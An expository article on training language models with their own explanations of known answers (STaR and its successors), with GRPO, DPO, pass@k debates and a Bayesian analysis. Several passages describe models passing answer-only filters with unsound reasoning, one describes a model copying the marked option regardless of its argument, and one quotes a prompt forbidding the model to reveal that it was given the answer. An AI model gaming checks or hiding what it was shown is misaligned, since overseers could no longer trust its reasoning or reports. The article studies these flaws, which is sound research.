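# Training language models on their own explanations of known answers

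## Background: how a model learns from good and bad solutions

A language model that cannot solve a mathematics problem can often explain why the answer is right once it has seen it. Researchers have trained models on such explanations since 2022, when a method called STaR was introduced. The model reads a question with its known answer and writes reasoning that leads from the question to the answer. Researchers then train it to produce that reasoning from the question alone. Known answers are far more plentiful than worked solutions by experts, so the method would be valuable if it worked reliably. It has helped a great deal in some experiments and done harm in others. To tell these cases apart, the reader needs to know a little about how these models are trained.

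### Questions, answers and the reasoning in between

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps", which the model writes before its final answer. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses everything it has written as input for the next token, so the steps serve as working memory. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model of 6 billion parameters on school word problems. Its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer. Writing steps did not always help at first. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that their models did worse on competition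 problems when the models wrote out steps before answering.

Those two papers also introduced the benchmarks that recur in this literature. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 competition problems rated from 1 (easiest) to 5 in difficulty.

Both datasets come with worked solutions, which are expensive to produce. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes how contractors wrote the GSM8K problems and other contractors solved them again as a check. This is feasible for school arithmetic, but far fewer people can write solutions to harder problems. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to university students, one who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. A final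 answer, by contrast, is a number or a short expression, and the setter of an exam has usually published it already. A program can also check it. Each MATH solution puts its answer in a marked box, and the grading script compares the contents of the box with the known answer.

This check gives the outcome reward. For a question q, the model writes a chain c and an answer a, and the known correct answer is a\*. The reward is 1 if a = a\* and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the chain contains. Cobbe and colleagues warned that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (May 2026) compared chains that had all reached the correct answer and found worse reasoning on the problems that the model rarely solved.

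### Three ways to train on a solution

Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π. Let y be its full response to a question q, including both the chain and the answer. The policy gives y a probability π(y | q), the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the question and the tokens before it. Training changes the model's parameters so that some texts become more probable and others less. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) showed that the common methods share one form. Each takes a text, computes the parameter change that would make it more probable, and multiplies that change by a coefficient. A text with a positive coefficient is a positive sample. The methods differ in where the texts come from and how they set the coefficient.

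Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. It minimizes −log π(y | q) on a given set of target texts, so every target gets the same positive coefficient and no text gets a negative one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, works on pairs. The method grew out of human judgments about which of two replies is better, but a correct and an incorrect solution make a pair just as well. Its loss for one pair is

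$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid q)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred text and y_l the rejected one. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from just before this training began. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a positive number. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference model is enough to lower the loss. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall while the preferred text remains very improbable, as long as the rejected text becomes even more improbable.

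Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is a form of reinforcement learning and needs no prepared texts. For each question the policy writes a group of G solutions, and each solution i receives a reward r_i. Its coefficient, called the advantage, is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

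The full objective, which training maximizes, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\;-\;\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where |y_i| is the length of solution i in tokens, and ρ_{i,t} is the probability of its t-th token under the current policy divided by the probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio further than ε from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours. The last term is a penalty: the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β_KL sets the price of moving. *DeepSeekMath* scored solutions with a trained reward model. Much later work plugs in the outcome reward directly, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable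 rewards.

### When every sample is wrong

If one solution in a group of eight is correct, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with mean 0.125 and standard deviation √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The correct solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. With m correct solutions out of G, each correct one gets √((G − m)/m) and each wrong one gets −√(m/(G − m)). With four correct out of eight, these advantages are 1 and −1. A correct solution's advantage is largest when it is the only correct one in the group, as one would want.

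If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) states that the group then gives no gradient apart from the penalty term. The policy learns nothing about the question, and the penalty pulls it back toward the reference model. The same happens when all eight are right, but then the policy has little left to learn.

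All-wrong groups are common on hard questions. The success rate μ is the probability that a single sampled solution is correct, so all G solutions in a group fail with probability (1 − μ)^G. At μ = 1% and G = 8, this is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Larger groups help but require more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 solutions per question, and at μ = 1%, about 53% of such groups would still contain no correct solution. At μ = 0.01%, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight would contain a correct solution.

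Most recipes avoid the problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong solution, and also drops the penalty. Hard questions then don't harm the model, but it doesn't learn from them either. He et al. went further and chose their training problems from those that an earlier, very compute-intensive search had already solved.

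### Where a positive sample can come from

To learn from a question it always fails, a policy needs a positive sample from somewhere other than its own unaided attempts.

The obvious candidate for a good solution is a chain of reasoning written by an expert. It is sound, but it costs money, and its wording may be unlike anything the model being trained would write. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ExPO* that this difference in wording matters more than one would expect. A stronger model can write the chain more cheaply, but this is not an option for whoever is training the strongest model.

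Collecting the policy's own correct answer-blind chains, which it writes seeing only the question, takes only computing time. One samples many solutions, keeps those whose answer matches the known one, and trains the policy on them. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of doing this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fresh samples from the policy as it trained gave about the same results early on as samples drawn once from the initial model, and clearly better results later. But sampling provides no correct chains for questions the policy never answers correctly.

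An answer-conditioned chain is one the policy writes when given both the question and the answer. Suppose a shop raises a price by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%, and the price is now £48. The question is what the price was at first. A weak model may write that the two changes cancel out, and answer £48. Shown the correct answer, £50, the same model may write: "Raising by 20% multiplies the price by 1.2, and cutting by 20% multiplies it by 0.8. Together that is 0.96. So 0.96 times the first price is 48, and 48 divided by 0.96 is 50." Training then removes the answer from the prompt and treats this text as a solution to the question alone.

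The explanation need not be that good. The model could also have written that the two changes nearly cancel and that £50 is a little more than £48, which reaches the right answer and earns the same outcome reward of 1. How often a model writes a sound explanation has to be measured. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed a small model the answers to 50 questions it had failed in all eight attempts. For more than half of them, the model wrote reasoning that GPT-5, acting as judge, found coherent and free of any sign that the writer had seen the answer.

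### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The case for adding outside positive samples depends on what reinforcement learning can do without them, which researchers have debated since 2025. They mainly use pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each sampled solution to a question is correct with probability μ, the expected pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k also reflects solutions that the model finds only rarely. For example, a question with μ = 1% has a pass@256 of 0.92, but one with μ = 0.01% has only 0.025.

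*DeepSeekMath* reported in 2024 that its reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but did not change pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that this pattern is general. Across several model families and benchmarks, the trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. They concluded that the training concentrates probability on solutions the base model can already find and loses some others. They also found that training on a stronger model's reasoning chains did add new patterns of reasoning.

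A large k could reward lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest GSM8K problems the base model had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 out of 25. A study by He and colleagues ruled out lucky guesses by using formal proofs, which the proof checker Lean accepts only if every step holds. GRPO again improved results with up to 16 samples but fell below the base model with many more. The researchers traced this to "rank bias", meaning that GRPO raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely but almost never raised that of the rarest ones in a group. So they cut the reward for the likelier proofs by up to a quarter. Together with a stronger penalty and a second pass over each batch, this let the model solve 8,065 of 9,600 training theorems, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the untrained model with the same number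 of attempts. At least part of the narrowing therefore comes from the details of the algorithm and can be fixed.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public models. At the usual limits on solution length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and none did after correction for multiple tests. Base models tend to write longer solutions, so a tight limit cuts off more of theirs and distorts the comparison. With a generous limit and 1,060 fresh problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models did fall below their base model, with the crossover somewhere between 10 and about 60 samples. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss.

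Yang also found that the training improves performance on hard problems on average. The trained model falls behind the base model at large k because, on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, it settles on one wrong answer and repeats it. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts; after training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. Still, in Yang's controlled runs, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096, while supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

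A model's pass@k can fall even if it has learned to solve some new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training and saw some go from no success in 256 attempts to solvable, while a larger number went the other way. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a problem with a success rate of 0.1% fails 256 times in a row about three times in four. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a related pattern in a trillion-parameter model, where pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising.

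*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attributes most of the gain at k = 1 to reliability and to finishing within the length limit. It credits new knowledge only where the base model completes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong, and it finds few such cases. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would still get all eight attempts wrong about two times in three, so this test can count problems the model sometimes solves as new knowledge. Finding so few cases with such a lenient test suggests more strongly that new knowledge is rare. Whether reinforcement learning can extend a model's reach is still debated, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). The claim that it never can looks too strong, but the weaker claim that it seldom does so on problems where the model almost never succeeds has held up well.

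Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, give the clearest account of why. They trained very small models from scratch on a puzzle game in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. Before reinforcement learning began, they computed how many groups in the whole run should contain at least one successful switch. This count predicted whether a run would learn to switch, with a chance of 10% at about 10 such groups, 50% at 35, and 90% at 80. When the games used for the initial training showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times the training budget. The threshold shifted with the training recipe and may not carry over to large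 models.

Those first successes can come from more computing or from outside help. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) provided outside help through a teacher-guided curriculum on only 128 problems that the model could not solve. This raised the model's pass@k on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, at every k up to 256.

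## 2022: Explaining the answer to problems the model got wrong

In March 2022, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, proposed getting those first successes from the answer key alone. At the time, there were two common ways to make a model reason in steps. One was to fine-tune it on worked solutions, which somebody had to write. The other was few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. This took little work but was usually less accurate than fine-tuning a model on thousands of bare answers. STaR uses about ten worked examples to turn a large set of bare answers into a large set of worked solutions.

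### The algorithm

The method needs a pretrained model, a dataset of questions with their answers, and the worked examples. Each round goes as follows.

1. The current model attempts every question, with the worked examples in its prompt. It writes one chain c per question, followed by an answer a. It decodes greedily, which means that it always picks the most probable next token.
2. A program compares a with the known answer a\* and keeps the chain if they match.
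3. The model tries the questions it got wrong a second time, now with the answer in the prompt as a hint. On multiple-choice questions the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option. The worked examples carry the same mark, so the model can see how to argue for a marked option. The program again keeps only chains that end in a\*.
4. The program deletes the hint. What remains is a training example with the bare question, the chain and the answer, and it looks just like one from step 2.
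5. Researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on the chains from both attempts.
6. The resulting model becomes the current model, and the next round begins. The rounds stop when accuracy levels off.

In step 5, Zelikman and colleagues start from the original model every time to avoid overfitting. The model trained in one round therefore affects the next round only by generating its training data.

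Zelikman and colleagues called the second attempt "rationalization", meaning only that the model writes a chain of reasoning when given the answer. Critics later used the same word for arguing backward from a conclusion, and the term "hinted step" avoids that confusion.

### Why the loop stalls without hints

Without step 3, the model trains only on questions it already answers correctly. This works for a while, because practice on easy questions helps with slightly harder ones. Eventually the model gets through a round without solving any new questions. The next training set is then nearly the same as the last, and since each round fine-tunes the same original model, the result is nearly the same too. GRPO has the same problem when every solution in a group is wrong. The hinted step is meant to supply a positive sample for questions the model fails to solve on its own.

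Zelikman and colleagues related the loop without hints to a policy gradient, the standard way of doing reinforcement learning on a model that samples its outputs. Write J for the expected number of correct answers over the dataset, which is the sum of the success rates μ of its questions:

$$J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(c,a)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q_i)}\big[\mathbf{1}(a=a_i^*)\big]$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expectation is a sum over all possible outputs, each weighted by its probability π. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the gradient is an average over the same samples:

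$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(c,a)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q_i)}\big[\mathbf{1}(a=a_i^*)\,\nabla\log\pi(c,a\mid q_i)\big]$$

Each correct output gets a coefficient of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, which is equivalent to the filter in step 2. Fine-tuning on the filtered chains follows this gradient with two shortcuts. Greedy decoding replaces random sampling, which reduces noise but leaves only one chain per question to train on. Training also takes many steps on the same batch of chains, although the policy moves away from the model that generated them.

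Hinted chains don't fit this derivation, because the expectation is over chains the policy generates from the question alone. Zelikman and colleagues suggested treating hinted chains as off-policy samples, drawn from the distribution of chains given both question and answer, and left the connection to future work. STaR gives every chain it keeps the same weight, whereas an exact off-policy estimate would use weights that depend on how probable each chain is without the hint.

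### Results with GPT-J

The experiments used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the simplest task, the model added two numbers of one to five digits. It wrote out the working column by column, including the carries, before giving the sum.

With worked examples in the prompt but no training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After one round of training with hints, it got 32% right. It learned sums of several lengths at once with hints, whereas without them it stayed poor at n-digit sums until it was good at sums of n − 1 digits. The hints may not be the only reason it learned faster. The hinted runs trained for 300 steps in the first round instead of the usual 40, because the hints provided so many more examples. Without hints, 300 steps made the model overfit to one-digit sums.

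After 16 rounds, STaR's overall accuracy on addition was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without any working. Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, and the model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on. Addition suits the method well because a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong sum, so checking the answer comes close to checking the reasoning.

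The other two tasks were GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out. Zelikman and colleagues reported these results for GPT-J:

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
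| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Share of training questions with a hinted chain | 8.5% | 0.5% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR with hints scored close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Most of the improvement over fine-tuning on answers alone came from the loop without hints. The hints added 3.7 points, or about 45 of the 1,221 test questions. Zelikman and colleagues reported the round that scored best on those same questions, which inflates the scores of both versions a little.

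The runs in the table kept the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. When the researchers left the examples out, the hints helped more, raising accuracy by 9 points, from 60.9% to 69.9%.

On GSM8K, the hints raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or 8 of the 1,319 test problems. Even this small gain may not come from the hints, because the version with hints ran for 46 rounds and the version without them ran for 36. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that hints do not substantially improve performance on this task.

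Hinted chains covered only 0.5% of the training questions, or about 37 of 7,473. Including the chains from first attempts, the model had something to train on for 28.7% of the questions. If the algorithm ran as published, GPT-J failed to reach the right answer on the other 71% even with that answer in its prompt. Explaining a known answer also takes some mathematical ability, and GPT-J had little. The newer model that Lin and colleagues tested had far more. The GSM8K result is therefore weak evidence for or against hinted chains, because the training data contained hardly any.

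A model can also be too weak for the loop to start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve through the loop even on addition. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, found that no variant of STaR improved the newer Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K. But the loop without hints reached 76.0% with Qwen 2.5 3B, which has half as many parameters as GPT-J.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

The filter checks only the final answer, and Zelikman and colleagues published examples of bad chains that passed it. Many state the answer without giving a reason for it. For a question about what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, so the answer was increased knowledge. Other chains contain a true but useless statement. For a question about a squirrel that ran home and where a small dog was likely to be barking, the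 model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree."

Hinted chains had the same faults. The appendix to *STaR* prints ten of them, picked at random from those GPT-J wrote before any fine-tuning. Three contain no argument and just restate the question before giving the option marked as correct. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that such chains resemble "template-matching more than reasoning", though they judged the model's hinted chains to be about as good overall as those it wrote without seeing the answer.

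The strangest case came from runs that kept the hint in some training examples so that the model would not forget how to use it. The model learned that the marked option is always right. On a question about where a man was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, its reasoning no longer had any influence on its answer. It argued that people wait for flights at airports and then answered "train station", the marked option.

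Unsound chains make up a larger share of those that pass the filter when guesses are more likely to be right. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 50 of 100 questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, about 10 of the guesses are right, so 10 of the 60 chains that pass the filter are unsound. With two options, about 25 of the 75 that pass are unsound. Zelikman and colleagues identified yes-or-no questions as a setting where STaR works poorly for this reason, and had no solution.

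A hint weakens the filter further. In the five-option example, the model gets a second try at the 40 questions it guessed wrong. If it picks the marked option but reasons no better than before, all 40 new chains pass, and half of the training set is unsound. Free-form answers are harder to guess, but flawed solutions also passed on GSM8K. When the model's solution had far fewer steps than the human one, the model had usually reached the answer by accident. One exception was a problem that asks how many bottles a house receives if a delivery man leaves half of each kind from a van carrying 180 bottles. The human solution works through each kind of drink separately, while the model halved 180.

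Zelikman and colleagues also warned that hints could amplify bias. If the answers in a dataset reflect a stereotype, the model might not reach them unaided. With the hint, it writes an argument for the stereotype and is then trained on that argument.

An alternative to the hint is to sample more chains at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, and keep any that reach the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and got worse models than from the plain loop without hints. More of the correct answers came from wrong reasoning. On addition, the model's written working degenerated into nonsense, and the model stopped improving. Sampling is also slower, since ten chains take about ten times as long to generate as one.

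### The comparison with human explanations

To see whether training had improved the reasoning and not just the answers, Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for CommonsenseQA answers. They used 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. Each question came with the model's explanations from before and after training and a human explanation from an existing dataset. Each crowdworker saw ten questions, with the explanations in random order. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the model's explanation from after training above the one from before than the reverse (p = 0.039). They were 74% more likely to rank it above the human explanation than the reverse (p < 0.001).

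The second result is less impressive than it sounds because the human explanations were often terrible. For a question about the geological feature in which fungus grows (a cave), the explanation was "Rivers flow trough valleys", a sentence that appears more than 400 times in one version of the human dataset. Another explanation was "This word was most relevant". Zelikman and colleagues said they did not take the result as a sign of human-level explanations, and attributed it to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people.

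The trained model in this comparison had learned without the hinted step. The crowdworkers' judgments therefore support training on chains that were generated without the answer and passed the filter, but they are not evidence about the quality of hinted chains or what a model learns from them.

### What later methods kept

Nearly all later self-training methods kept the answer filter, and many dropped the hint. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues did both in ReST-EM, the method introduced in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). Google's PaLM 2 models wrote 32 solutions to each problem in MATH at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers kept up to 10 solutions per problem with the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. This raised the largest model's accuracy on MATH by 6.34 points and worked better than training on human solutions. They left out the hint because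 in preliminary experiments it led to many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues had made the same complaint about high-temperature sampling. Each group rejected the other's technique for letting through bad reasoning, and neither published numbers comparing the two. They may have disagreed because they used different models and tasks. PaLM 2 was much more capable than GPT-J, so its random samples were less likely to be nonsense. The answers to competition problems are also hard to guess, which makes the filter stricter for unaided solutions but not for hinted ones, since the hint gives the model the answer.

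Most of the field, like Singh and colleagues, did without hints. Koh and colleagues list four successors to STaR (V-STaR, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, B-STaR and Lean-STaR) that use no hints and instead draw more samples per question. In their own experiments, they kept the hint for four datasets on science, common sense, causal reasoning and textual inference, but turned it off for two sets of math word problems because it "meaningfully degrades performance". They also report that the training of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two prominent reasoning models, included a STaR-like stage.

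Researchers still disagree about whether to restart from the original model each round. Koh and colleagues found that continuing from the previous round's model raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%. Singh and colleagues found that continuing made little difference on the coding problems used for training, but that restarting gave much better results on a different coding benchmark.

Some methods gave the hint a smaller role. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) used hinted chains only to fill a memory with one chain per question. Whenever the model later solved a question without the hint, the new chain replaced the stored one. They also pointed out that STaR gives too little weight to hard questions when the hinted step fails on them, as it did for most of GSM8K.

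*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) tested the hinted step more directly, on a different kind of task. A model was trained to judge which of two responses is better, explaining its reasoning first. When the test resembled the training data, fine-tuning on explanations written with the verdict in view worked much better than fine-tuning on correct explanations the model had written unaided. But on RewardBench, a broader test of such judges, the model trained on hinted explanations did worse than it had before training. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the hinted explanations were too unlike what the model would write by itself, so what it learned from them did not carry over to new tasks.

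The original recipe, including the hint, is still a standard point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026), for example, uses it as its main iterative baseline, although the recipe often makes models worse at judging how likely they are to be right. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues added hinted chains of thought for questions a model had failed to the model's own correct chains. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell by 4.0 points for one model and 1.5 for another.

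## 2023: What conditioning on the answer does to the probabilities of solutions

In 2023 two groups took up the probability theory that Zelikman and colleagues had left to future work. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) treated the chain of reasoning as a hidden variable between question and answer, which makes finding a good chain a problem of Bayesian inference. Phan and colleagues based a training method called TRICE on the same view. This theory is the best argument for training on explanations of known answers, but showing a model the answer isn't enough to make it sample from the distribution the theory describes.

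### The exact posterior

A dataset of bare answers records q and a\* but no reasoning. The policy still gives a probability π(c | q) to every chain it might write, and after each chain it gives the correct answer a probability s(c) = π(a\* | q, c). Averaging over chains gives the success rate:

$$\mu=\sum_c \pi(c\mid q)\,s(c)=\pi(a^*\mid q)$$

Now suppose you learn that the model answered correctly, but you can't see what it wrote. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it wrote chain c:

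$$\pi(c\mid q,a^*)=\frac{\pi(a^*\mid q,c)\,\pi(c\mid q)}{\pi(a^*\mid q)}=\frac{s(c)}{\mu}\,\pi(c\mid q)$$

This exact posterior multiplies each chain's answer-blind probability by s(c)/μ, so a chain gains probability if s(c) is above the average, μ, and loses it if s(c) is below.

In a simple example, the model can write only three chains of reasoning for a question. Chain A makes a tempting mistake, chain B is muddled but sometimes ends in the right answer, and chain C is sound.

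| | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability when the model sees only the question | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Success probability s(c) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product of the two | 0 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Probability under the exact posterior | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The products add up to μ = 0.018, and dividing each product by μ gives the last row. Chain C rises from one in a hundred to one in two. Chain B also rises to one in two, although it fails nine times in ten, because its 10% success rate is above the 1.8% average. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that a set of chains gains probability if its average success probability is above μ, and that if every chain in the set succeeds with probability at least τ, the set's probability grows by a factor of at least τ/μ. On a very hard question μ is small, so even chains that usually fail can gain probability.

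The average success probability under the posterior follows in one line, since the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

$$\sum_c \frac{s(c)}{\mu}\,\pi(c\mid q)\,s(c)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{\mu}=\frac{\mu^2+\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu}=\mu+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu}$$

The mean and variance here are over answer-blind chains. A variance is never negative, so conditioning on the answer can't lower the average. In the example, the mean of s² is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.009, and dividing by 0.018 gives 0.5. Zhou and colleagues proved in 2025 that the average does not fall, and Lin and colleagues proved the exact formula later that year. The gain is zero only when every chain is equally likely to succeed. This happens, for example, when a model guesses yes or no regardless of what it has written, because a correct answer then provides no information about the chain.

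Conditioning on the correct answer reweights a chain only by how likely that answer is to follow it. The posterior therefore favours a flawed chain that reaches the right answer as strongly as a sound one, just as STaR's answer filter keeps both.

The same algebra applies to any other score u(c) for a chain, such as its soundness or brevity. The score's average under the posterior is its answer-blind average plus Cov(s, u)/μ. Conditioning on the answer therefore improves soundness only if chains that are more likely to succeed also tend to be sounder. To prove its version of the result, *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) assumes that this covariance is not negative. The assumption is more plausible for numerical answers than for multiple-choice ones, which are easier to guess.

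### How far the posterior is from what the model writes unaided

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q over chains is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as P favours chains that Q makes improbable. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If P is the exact posterior and Q the answer-blind distribution, the ratio inside the logarithm is s(c)/μ, and so

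$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log\frac{1}{\mu}+\sum_c \pi(c\mid q,a^*)\log s(c)\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{\mu}$$

The inequality holds because s(c) is at most 1, which makes its logarithm zero or negative. In the example, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.09) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01), or about 2.8 nats, and the limit is log(1/0.018), about 4.0.

The limit on the divergence grows slowly as questions get harder, reaching 13.8 nats at a success rate of one in a million. A chain's divergence is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so a 300-token chain would average less than 0.05 nats per token. Chains from the exact posterior would therefore look much like what the model writes anyway, but this limit doesn't apply to solutions written by human experts.

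A simple way to sample from the exact posterior is to have the policy write a chain and an answer from the question alone, and keep the chain if the answer is correct. A chain is written and kept with probability π(c | q)s(c), which is proportional to its posterior probability. STaR without its hints does the same, except that it decodes greedily. Getting one chain from the posterior takes 1/μ attempts on average, which is 56 in the example and 10,000 at a success rate of 0.01%.

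The exact posterior therefore contains only chains that the model could write unaided, and it raises a chain's probability by at most a factor of 1/μ. A perfect answer-conditioned sampler would only save time. But on questions where all of a model's attempts fail, a 10,000-fold speedup would let the model learn where it otherwise would not.

### Why a model shown the answer doesn't sample from the posterior

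A language model writes from left to right. To follow the exact posterior, it would have to choose each token c_t with probability

$$\pi(c_t\mid c_{<t},q,a^*)=\pi(c_t\mid c_{<t},q)\,\frac{s(c_{\le t})}{s(c_{<t})}$$

where s of an unfinished chain is the probability that the policy, continuing from that point without seeing the answer, ends with the correct answer. Estimating it means sampling many complete continuations, and doing so again at every step. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) describes this cost and takes the usual shortcut, which is to put the answer in the prompt. Its prompt also forbids the model to "state or imply that you were given the ground truth answer".

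The shortcut replaces the posterior with a different distribution. Given a question, an answer and a request for reasoning, the model writes whatever its training has made likely in that context. Ordinary training doesn't force this to match the posterior that Bayes' rule would give from the model's behaviour without the answer. Zhou and colleagues concede in an appendix that the "reverse conditional" in their proof "cannot be directly generated by the language model". They also argue informally that the chains should have similar distributions with and without the answer, because the two prompts differ by only a few tokens. But a few tokens can change the output completely, as the instruction "reply in French" does.

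A model that sees the answer may write things it would never write otherwise, such as "Since we are told the answer is 50, let us check it," or it may state the answer without an argument. Suppose the example has a chain D of this sort, which always leads to the correct answer but which the model writes only once in a billion answer-blind attempts. The exact posterior gives D a probability of about 6 in 100 million. A prompted model might instead write chain C half the time and chain D the other half. Its average success probability would then be 0.95, compared with 0.5 for the posterior, but its divergence from the answer-blind distribution would be about 12 nats, three times the limit for the exact posterior. Someone who checked only how well the chains predict the answer would prefer this mixture, and would then train the model to refer to an answer it won't have.

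The theorems apply only if a prompted model comes close to the posterior. Its chains are then better on average than its unaided ones, and not far from them in distribution. The theorems don't guarantee that any actual prompted model writes better chains, or chains that are likely without the answer, so researchers have to measure both. They can remove the answer from the prompt and compute the probability the model gives to the chain, and then to the correct answer after it.

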